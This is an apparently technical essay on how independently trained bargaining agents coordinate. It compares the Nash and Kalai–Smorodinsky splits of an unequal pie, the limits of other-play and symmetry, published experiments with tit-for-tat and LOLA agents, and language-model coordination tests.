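The pie now has 90 slices. Player 1 values each slice it gets at 1. Player 2 values its first 45 slices at 1 each and has no use for any more. The pie could be a month of storage space in a shared warehouse, where player 2 owns only enough stock to fill half of it. The rules are otherwise the same as in the demand game, and each player demands a whole number of slices from 0 to 90.

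### Two fair splits of one pie

A deal that wastes nothing gives player 1 some number *x* of slices, between 45 and 90, and gives player 2 the other 90 − *x*. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two gains, which is

x(90 − x) = 2025 − (x − 45)².

This is largest when *x* is 45, so the Nash split gives each player 45 slices.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is 90 for player 1 and 45 for player 2. If player 1 gets x slices, then x/90 = (90 − x)/45, so x = 60. Player 1 gets 60 slices and player 2 gets 30, each two thirds of its maximum.

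The egalitarian rule agrees with Nash here. The utilitarian rule does not choose, because every deal that wastes nothing has a total of 90.

Reasonable people could defend either split. The Nash split gives player 2 everything it could use but player 1 only half of what it could use, which a supporter of Kalai and Smorodinsky would call one-sided. A supporter of Nash could answer that nobody proposed giving player 2 more than 45 slices, so its indifference to any more is a poor reason to take away 15 that it wants.

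Now suppose one firm trains its agents toward the Nash split and another firm trains its agents toward the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. The table shows the payoffs to player 1 and player 2:

| | Player 2 follows Nash (asks 45) | Player 2 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky (asks 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows Nash (asks 45) | 45, 45 | 45, 30 |
| Player 1 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky (asks 60) | 0, 0 | 60, 30 |

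Two agents from the same firm earn a total of 90 when they play each other. If the Nash agent is player 1 and meets the other firm's agent, they leave 15 slices unclaimed. With the roles reversed, they ask for 105 slices between them and get nothing. The two mixed pairings average 37.5.

### Why no relabeling connects the two splits

Other-play could treat this mismatch as an accident of naming if some relabeling turned one split into the other. No relabeling does. The proof uses the definition of symmetry that Tewolde and colleagues take from Nash:

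1. A relabeling renames the players' actions and may also exchange the players. Each player's payoff in any outcome must equal the payoff, in the renamed outcome, of the player who takes its place.
2. With two players, a relabeling can therefore turn an outcome that pays (x, y) only into one that pays (x, y) or (y, x).
3. The Nash split pays (45, 45), so a relabeling can turn it only into another outcome that pays (45, 45).
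4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky split pays (60, 30), so it is not a relabeling of the Nash split.

Whatever the details of the demand game, if two rules select payoffs that differ by more than a swap of the players, no relabeling turns one rule's outcome into the other's.

Other-play has even less to work with in this game, because the only relabeling is the identity. The players can't be swapped, because player 1 can earn 90 and player 2 can earn at most 45. Player 1's demands can't be swapped with one another, because a demand of *x* pays either *x* or nothing. The same is true of player 2's demands up to 45. Player 2's larger demands all pay at most 45, but they can't be swapped either, because each is compatible with fewer of player 1's demands than the one before it. Training both agents on the total payoff doesn't create any new relabelings.

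When the identity is the only symmetry, other-play is the same as self-play, and Muglich and colleagues point out that each of the best policies then forms its own equivalence class. If both firms train on the total payoff, 46 splits tie for best, one for each value of *x* from 45 to 90. If each training run were equally likely to end at any of them, agents from two different runs would earn an average total of about 38. Firms that use other-play perfectly could therefore do about as badly as firms that follow rival fairness rules.

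A firm can avoid the tie by training on the product of the gains, which has a single best split, or on the smaller of the two fractions x₁/90 and x₂/45, which is largest at the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. If two firms choose differently, they are no longer solving the same problem. In the label-free coordination problem, each principal trains on a relabeled copy of one game, and Treutlein and colleagues require the rewards in the copies to match exactly. The product rises to 2,025, while the smaller fraction never exceeds two thirds. Relabeling doesn't change reward values, so it can't turn one firm's training game into the other's.

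*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways players can use symmetry to settle on one equilibrium. Two equilibria belong to the same orbit if one of the game's relabelings turns one into the other. If exactly one equilibrium is alone in its orbit, it stands out. In an even pie, the equal split stands out this way among exact divisions, because exchanging the players changes all the others. If several equilibria are alone in their orbits, the players must also agree on which is most salient. In the unequal pie, every equilibrium is alone in its orbit, so symmetry cannot help the players choose.

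### How hard it is to find a game's symmetries

Checking the unequal pie by hand took a few lines because its demands are ordered numbers. The general task is harder, and Tewolde and colleagues have worked out how much harder.

They prove that deciding whether a game has any relabeling besides the identity is as hard as graph automorphism, the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a network can trade names without changing which nodes are linked. To translate a game into a network, they create nodes for the players, the actions and the combinations of actions, and write the payoffs on the links, so that a relabeling of the game corresponds to a renaming of the network. To translate a network into a game, they have two players each pick a node, with payoffs that depend on whether the two nodes are the same, neighbors or neither. The problem is therefore this hard even in two-player games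 where the players' interests are fully shared or fully opposed.

Other versions of the task are as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of matching two differently labeled networks. These include fully describing a game's symmetries and deciding whether any relabeling exchanges two players. No known algorithm solves graph isomorphism in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, though the best one comes fairly close.

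When each player has only a few actions, Tewolde and colleagues can find all the symmetries in polynomial time, because the difficulty comes from several players having many actions. They can also quickly find every relabeling that exchanges players but keeps the numbering of their actions. This is the symmetry that matters most for dividing a pie. A program could test for it by checking, across all 8,281 pairs of demands, that player 1's payoff for asking *x* against *y* equals player 2's payoff for asking *x* against *y*. The unequal pie fails this test because asking for 90 against a demand of 0 is worth 90 to player 1 and 45 to player 2.

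Nash proved in 1951 that every game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding such an equilibrium is, in the worst case, as hard as finding any equilibrium. Symmetries speed up the search when they group the actions into a few orbits. In the unequal pie, the players have 182 demands between them and each is in an orbit of its own, so even a perfect symmetry finder would neither speed up the firms' search nor rule out any equilibrium.

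### Both rules pass every test of symmetry

Both rules satisfy the symmetry axiom, but it applies only when the players' positions are interchangeable, and here they are not. Both also satisfy the stronger condition of anonymity, so that does not distinguish them either. If player 1 were the one with the limited appetite, the Nash rule would still select (45, 45) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would select (30, 60), its earlier result with the payoffs swapped.

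The same is true of renaming the demands. A program that calculates either the Nash split or the Kalai–Smorodinsky split returns the same split on every relabeled copy of the game, once the names are translated back. A ban on arbitrary labels therefore excludes neither program. Treutlein and colleagues' formal problem would admit either one as a learning algorithm, and two principals who used the same one would always coordinate.

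Stastny and colleagues use a symmetry condition to rule out unreasonable outcomes. They call a welfare function impartial if swapping the players leaves an outcome's score unchanged. In one of their examples, the players can coordinate on payoffs of (15, 10) or (1, 11). An impartial function must give (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1), and both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1). Every impartial function that also gives a higher score when both players gain therefore ranks (15, 10) above (1, 11).

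This test removes none of the 46 splits of the unequal pie that waste nothing. They all have the same total, so none of them can be better for both players than another split or its mirror image. The rival splits remain, as does the extreme one that gives player 1 all 90 slices. Stastny and colleagues similarly conclude that in asymmetric bargaining, welfare functions can filter out unreasonable equilibria but may leave several reasonable ones, which the principals can disagree about.

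### Renamings that preserve only the total

A designer could relax the definition of a relabeling. Muglich and colleagues' expected return symmetries need only turn the best self-play policies into other best policies, and both rival splits total 90. Suppose both firms train on the total and add one relabeling that swaps player 1's demands of 45 and 60 and player 2's demands of 45 and 30. This relabeling turns the Nash split into the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and vice versa.

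Other-play now pairs each convention half the time with itself, for a total of 90, and half the time with its rival, for an average of 37.5, so both conventions score 63.75. A split of 50 and 40 uses none of the swapped demands, so it still scores 90. Training will therefore move away from both rules to a third split that neither rule selects. There are 44 such splits, and two firms could easily choose different ones.

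Muglich and colleagues show why this kind of retreat makes sense when the players share a reward. In their version of the cat-and-dog game, a correct guess earns 10 points for a cat and 11 for a dog, and showing Bob the pet subtracts 5. The unequal rewards rule out every relabeling except the identity, so ordinary other-play is the same as self-play, and separate runs can learn opposite codes for Alice's signal. When the renamings also swap the two codes, training settles on showing the pet. Both players gain equally from this safer policy, but in the pie, retreating to 50 and 40 gives player 1 ten fewer slices than the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and player 2 five fewer than the Nash split.

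The swap also does not meet Muglich and colleagues' exact definition. That definition covers only games with a shared reward, so the firms had to agree to train on the total. If each agent maximized its own payoff, the swap would take 15 slices from one player and give them to the other.

The definition also considers only policies that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected reward from that action and α sets how much the agent experiments. With α = 1, the value the researchers used in Hanabi, an agent that has learned to ask for 45 does so about 63% of the time, asks for 44 about 23% of the time, and occasionally asks for less. On average it asks for 0.58 slices too few. With two such agents, the average total is 88.84 under both rival conventions.

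The convention that gives player 1 all 90 slices has a higher total, 89.42, because player 2 cannot ask for less than zero. The definition keeps only the policies with the highest total, so it keeps this one and discards both fair splits. A renaming then qualifies only if it leaves the 90–0 policy unchanged. Every demand has a different probability under that policy, so the identity is again the only renaming that qualifies.

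In practice, Muglich and colleagues learn approximate symmetries from a small pool of trained policies. A designer whose pool contained the two rival conventions might well find a renaming between them. Swapping only the main demands would not work, because agents that sometimes ask for 44 or 43 would keep doing so after the swap, and the average total would fall from 88.8 to 64.8. Muglich and colleagues similarly note that their definition depends on the exact differences in value between actions, not just on the total return.

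A renaming that also moves the neighboring demands does much better, turning each rival convention into the other with almost no loss. It swaps player 1's demands from 31 to 45 with those from 46 to 60, in order, and player 2's demands from 16 to 30 with those from 31 to 45. But under other-play, the only splits that still score 90 are those the renaming leaves unchanged. All of them give player 2 at most 15 slices, although the method was meant to settle whether player 2 should get 45 or 30.

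A designer who allowed every renaming of the 46 best splits into one another would get a different answer again, because no demand that belongs to one of those splits could then serve as a convention. The best remaining policy is for player 1 to ask for 44 and player 2 for 46. The total payoff is 89 because player 2 has no use for its last slice. This policy is the pie's equivalent of the 0.9 lever, and it comes very close to the Nash split. It is possible only because player 2 can ask for that extra slice. If the game limited player 2 to demands of 45 or less, the best policy would be for player 1 to ask for 44 and player 2 to ask for a random amount.

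Each list of renamings thus favors a different division, so a designer who chooses the list is in effect choosing how to split the pie.

### Bargaining over the rule

Two firms could instead use other-play with tie-breaking, in which all principals rank the tied policies by the same function. This function could be the product of gains or the smaller of the two fractions. Either would lead both firms to the same split every time, but choosing between them is difficult.

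The firms' choice of rules is itself a game, with the payoffs shown in the table above. If both firms choose Nash, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both choose Kalai–Smorodinsky. Player 1's firm earns 15 more when both use Kalai–Smorodinsky than when both use Nash, and player 2's firm earns 15 less. If each firm chooses the rule it prefers, they get (0, 0). If each chooses the rule the other prefers, they get (45, 30) and waste 15 slices.

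The firms can also choose at random in equilibrium. Player 1's firm picks Kalai–Smorodinsky one time in three, and player 2's firm picks it three times in four. They fail to reach a deal one time in twelve, and their average payoffs are 45 and 30, no better than if each had picked the rule that favors the other player. The firms still disagree over which rule to use, though this conflict is smaller than the original one over how to divide the pie.

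The firms could apply a bargaining rule to this new problem, but the answer depends on what happens if they fail to agree on one. If both get nothing, the Nash rule again gives (45, 45). The most the two firms could get is now 60 and 45 respectively, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about (51.4, 38.6), and the firms still disagree, though by less.

They could repeat the process, bargaining each time over the range between their latest proposals. The Nash proposal would stay at (45, 45), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky proposal would give player 1 about 51.4, then 48, then 46.5, and so on, approaching the Nash split. But nothing requires player 1's firm to start, and each round would reduce the share its rule first gave it.

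If the firms fail to agree on a rule, however, they can deploy cautious agents that ask for 45 and 30. These demands are sure to succeed as long as the other firm uses one of the two rules. Measured from (45, 30), each firm can gain at most 15, and the possible gains form a symmetric problem. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules then all give the same expected payoff, (52.5, 37.5), which the firms can reach by tossing a fair coin between the two rules. After the toss, neither firm gains by having its agent follow the other rule, because that would lead to waste or no deal.

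Of the ways considered so far to settle the dispute, a coin toss is the most promising, but other-play could not have found it. The firms' choice of rule is symmetric only if they compare deals with the cautious outcome and ignore the clash, which leaves player 1's firm 45 worse off than playing safe and player 2's firm 30 worse off. Because these losses differ, no relabeling of the game exchanges the two firms. Firms that train their agents in isolation also cannot agree on the coin, on what each side of it means, or on what counts as failing to agree.

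A firm's stake in the choice of rule also depends on how often it expects to be in each role. A firm that is player 1 half the time and player 2 half the time earns 45 on average under either rule, and it loses only if its partners use a different one. For such firms, any shared tie-break will do, as in the two-stage lever game. This isn't true for a steelmaker that always sells and a carmaker that always buys, because their roles never switch.

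### Axioms that favor one rule

The firms might look for a reason to prefer one rule. The axioms that distinguish the rules provide reasons, and each axiom leads to a different split of the unequal pie.

To find the Nash solution, first suppose that both players value all 90 slices of a pie equally. Symmetry and efficiency then give each player 45 slices. If player 2 instead wants only 45 slices, some agreements are removed, but (45, 45) is still available, so it remains the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

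To find the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, we first double player 2's payoffs, which should not affect the agreement if payoffs only represent preferences. Each player's best possible payoff is now 90. In a smaller problem, the extreme agreements pay (90, 0) and (0, 90), a compromise pays (60, 60), and the players can use lotteries between them. This problem is symmetric, so the answer is (60, 60). The full pie contains all of these agreements, and the players' best possible payoffs are the same. By individual monotonicity, each player must get at least 60 in the full pie, and only (60, 60) gives both players that much. Halving player 2's payoff to undo the doubling gives (60, 30).

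Symmetry is only the starting point of each derivation. The firms disagree about which further axiom should extend the answer to the unequal pie, and the result is 45 or 30 depending on that axiom.

On this pie, the case against Kalai–Smorodinsky is easier to see than the case against Nash. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, player 2 loses 15 slices when its appetite shrinks, even though neither rule would have chosen the agreements that disappear. The Nash rule does not violate individual monotonicity here, because player 2 gets 45 slices with either appetite. The objection to Nash comes from other problems, in which a player gets less when the options improve. A firm that cares only about dividing this pie might therefore find the argument for Nash more persuasive, while a firm that wants one rule for all its negotiations has to consider both objections.

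Trying to bring symmetry back in by requiring firms to score outcomes with one fixed formula that treats the two gains alike assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives as well as impartiality. This is because the highest-scoring agreement under a fixed formula remains the highest-scoring one when other agreements are removed. The product of gains meets the requirement, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't, because its fractions depend on the most each player could have gained, which changes from one problem to the next.

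An agreement to use one rule would fit Treutlein and colleagues' revised version of zero-shot coordination, since "train toward the Nash split" is a short, high-level idea. The main obstacle is that player 1's firm would get 15 fewer slices by agreeing to it.

### Proof without an experiment

A brief search found no experiment that trains other-play on an unequal pie, so the argument here relies on proof and arithmetic. The closest experiments use shared rewards. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), for example, two players choose among ten levers for five rounds, and both earn the same reward when their choices match. Each player sees the levers under its own random numbering, an idea the paper takes from other-play.

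The proof covers only what the training objective rewards, and an experiment could show where learning ends up. Suppose each agent maximizes its own payoff and starts against a partner that names every demand equally often. Player 1 then does best by asking for 45 or 46, and player 2 by asking for 45. Separate runs without a fairness rule might therefore end near the Nash split much more often than a 46-way tie suggests, and their agents might do better together than the average of 38. This would not help a firm that has deliberately trained its agent to ask for 60.

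## Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and the coin game: agents trained on different fairness rules

Agents trained on different fairness rules have played each other in two games that Stastny and colleagues built for their 2021 experiments. The experiments measure how much worse independently trained agents do when their fairness rules differ than when only their training runs differ. The researchers did not use other-play or design either game to test the Nash rule against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and nobody appears to have trained agents on the unequal pie.

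### Two concerts with unequal payoffs

The first game is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing. The agents play many rounds and see each other's past choices, so they can also take turns.

| Plan | Payoffs per round | Sum | Minimum | Product |
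|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Take turns | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Maximizing the sum of payoffs selects Bach, maximizing the minimum selects Stravinsky, and maximizing the product, which is the Nash rule, selects taking turns. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects taking turns, which gives each player three quarters of their highest possible payoff (4 for one, 2 for the other). A Nash agent and a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent would therefore aim for the same outcome. They could still fail to coordinate if one started with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, even though they agree on what is fair.

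The two rules agree because halving player 1's payoffs makes the game symmetric, with (2, 1) for Bach and (1, 2) for Stravinsky. Symmetry and efficiency then require 1.5 for each player, which they get by taking turns, and a rule unaffected by rescaling must choose the same plan in the original game. Rescaling does affect rules that maximize the sum or the minimum. After the halving, all three plans total 3, so the sum no longer favors Bach, and taking turns, not Stravinsky, now has the highest minimum.

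Halving player 1's payoffs also changes which plans count as relabelings. Swapping both the players and the concerts turns "always Bach" into "always Stravinsky". This swap is a symmetry of the halved game, where each player's favorite concert pays 2, but not of the original, where player 1's favorite pays 4 and player 2's pays 2. The two plans are therefore relabelings of each other in the halved game but substantive rivals in the original, even though the games differ only in the unit for player 1's payoffs.

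The right version depends on what the numbers mean. If they are dollars of profit, Bach produces one more dollar per round than Stravinsky, and halving hides that. If they only encode each player's own preferences, there is no basis for saying that player 1 cares twice as much about its favorite concert as player 2 does about its own. The dispute between the sum and the minimum then comes from an arbitrary choice of units.

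Changing the units would not do the same for the unequal pie. Player 1's best deal there leaves player 2 with nothing, while player 2's best deal leaves player 1 with half of its maximum, and rescaling cannot change those fractions.

### Four games and two training methods

Stastny and colleagues compared this game with three others. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. Both games are social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, which in the Coin Game is for each agent to take only coins of its own color.

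The researchers created the fourth game, the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. Two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and only the agent of the matching color can collect the Disagreement coin. Always collecting the Cooperation coin gives the highest total reward but benefits one agent more than the other. A rule that also values equality lets the agent that benefits less sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

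One of the two training methods was LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. LOLA adds a term for the partner's next learning step. This term multiplies the effect of the partner's parameters on the agent's reward by the effect of the agent's parameters on the direction of that step. The designer does not give LOLA a fairness rule.

The other method, a form of tit-for-tat, does take a rule as an input:

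1. Train a pair of cooperative policies to maximize a chosen welfare function.
2. Train a punishment policy that makes the partner's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, compare the reward the partner got from its move with the reward it would have got from the cooperative move.
4. If the partner gained by deviating, simulate the game 20 steps ahead to decide how long to punish it.

The tit-for-tat agents maximized either the sum of payoffs or the sum minus a penalty for inequality. In the concert game, a large enough penalty leads to "always Stravinsky". Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues chose these two rules largely for convenience, according to an earlier account of the work, their March 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. Standard reinforcement learning can maximize both directly, but this is harder for a rule such as the Nash product,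 so the experiment leaves out the most famous pair of bargaining rules.

Payoffs in the four games are on different scales, so the researchers used a normalized score. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculated

(w(π) − w(π^d)) / (highest possible w − w(π^d)),

where π is the pair's behavior and π^d is a failure to cooperate. They kept the highest value over all the welfare functions. A pair therefore scores 1 if its behavior is ideal by any one of the rules. In the concert game, "always Bach" and "always Stravinsky" both score 1, and missing each other in every round scores 0. The score does not reveal who got the larger share.

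### What happened when the agents met

In both social dilemmas, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same fairness rule and sharply when they followed different ones.

The March 2021 draft gives the payoffs for the concert game, averaged over 40 training runs or 40 pairs of agents:

| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
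|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both on the sum, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both on the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequality-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequality-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one on each rule | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Two tit-for-tat agents with different rules never attended the same concert, whichever player had which rule. One always went to Bach and the other to Stravinsky. Neither was punishing the other, because a partner that misses the concert gains nothing and so doesn't count as a defector. The agents had no way to respond to a partner that wanted a different outcome.

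The LOLA agents ended up in a similar dispute, although nobody had given them a rule. Their policies depended only on the previous round's choices, and almost all runs settled near one of the three plans: always Bach, always Stravinsky or taking turns. When agents from different runs played each other, they averaged a total of 2.00 per round, less than the 2.25 that two players would average by tossing separate coins in every round.

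The tit-for-tat result for a shared rule makes the method look slightly better than it is. The published paper reports that some runs trained on the sum learned "always Stravinsky" instead and were discarded. A firm using tit-for-tat could also discard such runs on its own, because it knows which outcome its rule is meant to produce, but a firm using LOLA has no such target.

The bargaining Coin Game shows that a clash of rules can be lopsided. These are the normalized scores for pairs of separately trained tit-for-tat agents, with one player's rules in the rows and the other's in the columns:

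| | Sum only | Inequality-averse only | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different rules scored 0.12 with the rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The paper does not explain the gap, but it may come from the structure of the game. If the agent that benefits less from the Cooperation coin is inequality-averse, it will sometimes take a Disagreement coin. A partner trained to maximize the sum of rewards then treats this as a defection and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues confirm that their agents sometimes treated fair-minded moves as defections. With the rules swapped, one agent allows its partner an extra coin, but the partner never takes it, so no conflict arises. The unequal pie has the same pattern, since modest demands leave some slices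 unclaimed and ambitious demands end in no deal.

The evidence from LOLA is weaker in this game. Nearly all of its runs produced roughly equal outcomes, and the researchers labeled as "utilitarian" those slightly closer to the highest total payoff. Pairs with different labels did only slightly worse than pairs with the same label. The researchers dropped runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins.

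### Agents that switch rules

Stastny and colleagues address this problem by giving each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them and draws again from the set if it detects that its partner is following a different rule. It punishes only if no difference of rules can explain the partner's behavior. Stastny and colleagues call these agents norm-adaptive, where a norm consists of the behavior that complies with a rule, a test for violations, and a punishment.

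Suppose both agents in the concert game accept both rules, draw between them with equal chance and notice a mismatch after one round. They start matched half the time, and each new draw also matches them half the time, so on average they spend one round mismatched. If player 2 accepts only the inequality-averse rule, player 1 keeps drawing until it reaches that rule too. In the experiments, the agents failed to coordinate only if they accepted no rule in common.

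In the bargaining Coin Game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the agent trained on the sum also accepted the inequality-averse rule. It rose only to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent accepted both rules instead. The second gain may be smaller because the inflexible agent punishes its partner until the partner finds the right rule.

In the concert game, a flexible agent reaches a deal with a partner that insists on the other rule, while an inflexible agent gets nothing. A firm that expects a stubborn partner therefore has a reason to add rules to its set, but it also has a reason to look stubborn itself.

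### Why flexible agents can be exploited

The draft illustrates this with a house sale from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. If a buyer's agent has no authority to pay more than $16,000 and the seller knows it, the buyer wins, unless the seller has already committed to $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

The draft turns the concert game into a similar problem. Before play, each agent announces the rules it accepts. If they accept any of the same rules, they draw one of those at random. Otherwise, each follows its own favorite rule.

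| | Player 2 accepts both rules | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both rules | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A firm does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. This is the game of Chicken again. It has an equilibrium in which each firm insists one time in three, so one pairing in nine ends with nothing, and the firms average about 2.67 and 1.33. Both would do better if they trusted each other to be flexible. This problem does not arise when the players share a reward and only need to pick the same option, because announcing every option is then never worse than announcing one.

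The same protocol could settle the dispute over the unequal pie if the agents could talk before making their demands. Two agents that accept both rules would average (52.5, 37.5), as with the coin toss, but player 1's firm could get 60 by accepting only Kalai–Smorodinsky. The firms might also disagree about the odds of the draw, which Stastny and colleagues point out is a new bargaining problem.

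They also show that the trade-off does not come from their particular algorithm. Suppose player 1 plays its part of an equilibrium for rule w, and player 2 plays its part of an equilibrium for rule w′.

- Player 1 can't earn more than it would if both followed w′. If it could, it would have gained by leaving the w′ equilibrium, and no equilibrium allows that.
- For the same reason, player 2 can't earn more than it would if both followed w.

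In the concert game, if player 1 insists on the sum and player 2 on equality, they can therefore get at most 2 and 1. They can reach those payoffs only by missing each other in a third of the rounds and splitting the rest evenly between the two concerts. Any pair that does better includes at least one agent whose partner could gain by insisting. (The paper states a stronger limit, the lower of each player's payoffs in the two equilibria. This follows only if each agent uses the rule that favors it, as in this example.)

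An agent that punishes every deviation forever can do much worse than this limit. The paper proves that two such agents with different rules eventually punish each other for the rest of the game. In the concert game, each player's harshest punishment is to keep going to its own favorite concert, so permanent punishment looks the same as stubbornness and also gives both players a payoff of zero.

### What other-play would be expected to change

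Other-play would probably help little in the two social dilemmas, where separately trained agents already cooperated. In the concert game as Stastny and colleagues wrote it, the only relabeling that preserves the game is the one that changes nothing, so other-play is the same as self-play. Other-play agents should therefore settle on rival plans about as often as agents trained without it, and an agent trained to maximize the sum of payoffs should still earn nothing when paired with an inequality-averse agent.

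The result should change if both firms first divide each player's payoffs by the most that player could get. The game then becomes symmetric, and other-play should produce agents that choose at random until they meet, then either stay or take turns. If they agree on which, one player expects an average of 3 per round after the first meeting and the other 1.5, in the original units, compared with 1.30 and 0.70 for LOLA agents from different runs. Most of this change would come from the choice of units, and a firm that wants to maximize the sum of payoffs would have to give up its preference for Bach.

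In the bargaining Coin Game, other-play could help agents that already share a fairness rule. If the grid looks the same after a rotation or reflection, shuffling those views during training could remove habits tied to particular squares and raise the 0.82 that sum agents from different runs scored together. Other-play should do little for the 0.12 scored by agents trained on different rules. Relabeling can't turn a plan where both players always take the Cooperation coin into one where a player sometimes takes a Disagreement coin, because the two plans give the players different payoffs.

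An experiment could test these predictions with little compute by comparing three groups: other-play with the original payoffs, other-play with rescaled payoffs, and rescaled payoffs without other-play. The third group matters because rescaling might change what the agents learn even without shuffling. Adding a Nash agent and a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent would require a different game, such as the unequal pie.

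### Experiments since 2021

Later work addresses parts of this problem, but none of the follow-ups described here pairs agents trained on rival bargaining solutions in an asymmetric game. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a learned version of rule-switching. It shows that LOLA and related methods approximate a Stackelberg strategy, the best choice for a player that moves first and expects the other to adapt. If both players of Chicken reason this way, both push ahead. The same problem would arise in the asymmetric concert game, where player 1 would commit to Bach and player 2 to Stravinsky.

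Levi and colleagues have agents try different welfare functions over many episodes and increasingly choose the ones that earned them more reward. When two such agents met, both got better outcomes, and the agents performed no worse against ordinary learners. Because the agents choose welfare functions by the reward they bring, an agent facing a stubborn partner would presumably learn to give in, so it would still be exploitable.

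Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, apply relabeling to a network that decides how an agent should update its policy after each match. The network runs once with the original action names and once with the names exchanged, then averages the results, so the update can't depend on what the actions are called. The method ranked first overall in a tournament against established methods on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the original Coin Game, none of which is an asymmetric bargaining game. When the agent trains with a copy of itself, both receive the average of the two payoffs as their training signal, which builds in the utilitarian rule.

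Agents that adapt to their partners during play can be exploited. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against an adaptive partner learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents met in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each pushed the other toward cooperation. This seems unlikely to work in the concert game, because the Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious cooperative outcome, while here player 1 would press for Bach and player 2 for Stravinsky.

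*ConventionPlay* trains an agent to test whether its partner will adapt. If the partner adapts, the agent steers it toward the most valuable convention. Otherwise, the agent follows the partner's convention. This works when both agree on which convention is most valuable. The paper covers only cooperative games and suggests games with partly conflicting interests as an extension. It reports that the training method has trouble telling conventions apart when they give similar returns. The efficient splits of the unequal pie all give similar returns when the agents are trained on their shared total.

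*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to testing rival principles. In it, language-model agents aligned with different ethical frameworks negotiated over allocations and did not fully converge on a fair outcome. The paper attributes this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns the limits of combining individual rankings into a collective one. The 2021 agents failed for a simpler reason, since neither could change its rule. The language models also followed their assigned principles only loosely. On one of the paper's measures, a utilitarian agent scored 5.170, while an agent aligned with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, scored 5.541. The paper presents this as an example of an agent failing to maximize the measure that matches its own framework.

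## Language models that share words and labels

Two firms that deploy language models will often give them the same written description of the game, and the models learned what its words mean from overlapping collections of text. Treutlein and colleagues' label-free coordination problem assumes that principals share no names for the parts of a game, as can happen when two firms train agents from scratch and number the same levers differently. It therefore only partly describes agents built on language models.

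In the ten-lever game, shared names let two models earn more than they would with other-play. If both read a list of numbered levers, each can pull lever 1 and expect the other to do the same, and the pair earns 1 point instead of 0.9. Other-play cannot single out lever 1 because a relabeling can swap it with lever 2, but models that share the names can. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* traces the idea to Schelling, who argued that people often coordinate on outcomes that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. This approach works only if the same name stands out to both players.

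### Nine games with one shared reward

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests how often that happens. Both players in its games always receive the same reward, so the results bear on coordination but not on dividing a surplus. The researchers used text agents, which read the rules and the history and choose one move at a time, and code agents, which read the rules once and write a Python program that plays both roles. They counted each program as one training run, so they could pair player 1's half of one program with player 2's half of another. They told the agents in the prompts that partners would come from independent runs.

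Shared names have opposite effects in two of the nine games. One is a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can signal with a light at no penalty or lose 5 points to show Bob the animal. Showing the animal scores 5 points with any sensible partner, while a light code scores 10 if both players read it the same way.

The second game is a small version of Hanabi. Each player holds a card, 1 or 2, and the second player sees the first player's move (A, B or C). Playing B secures 8 points without a shared code. Playing A with one card and C with the other earns 10 if the second player knows which letter goes with which card.

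The table gives average scores for programs written by five models: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The last column gives the scores when every model's prompt also included a short written definition of good coordination.

| Game | Safe play | Both halves of one program | Halves by different models | Different models, with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
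| Cat and dog | 5 | 9.75 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ten-round version of cat and dog | 50 | 96.33 | 25.49 | 36.23 |
| Miniature Hanabi | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 7.10 |

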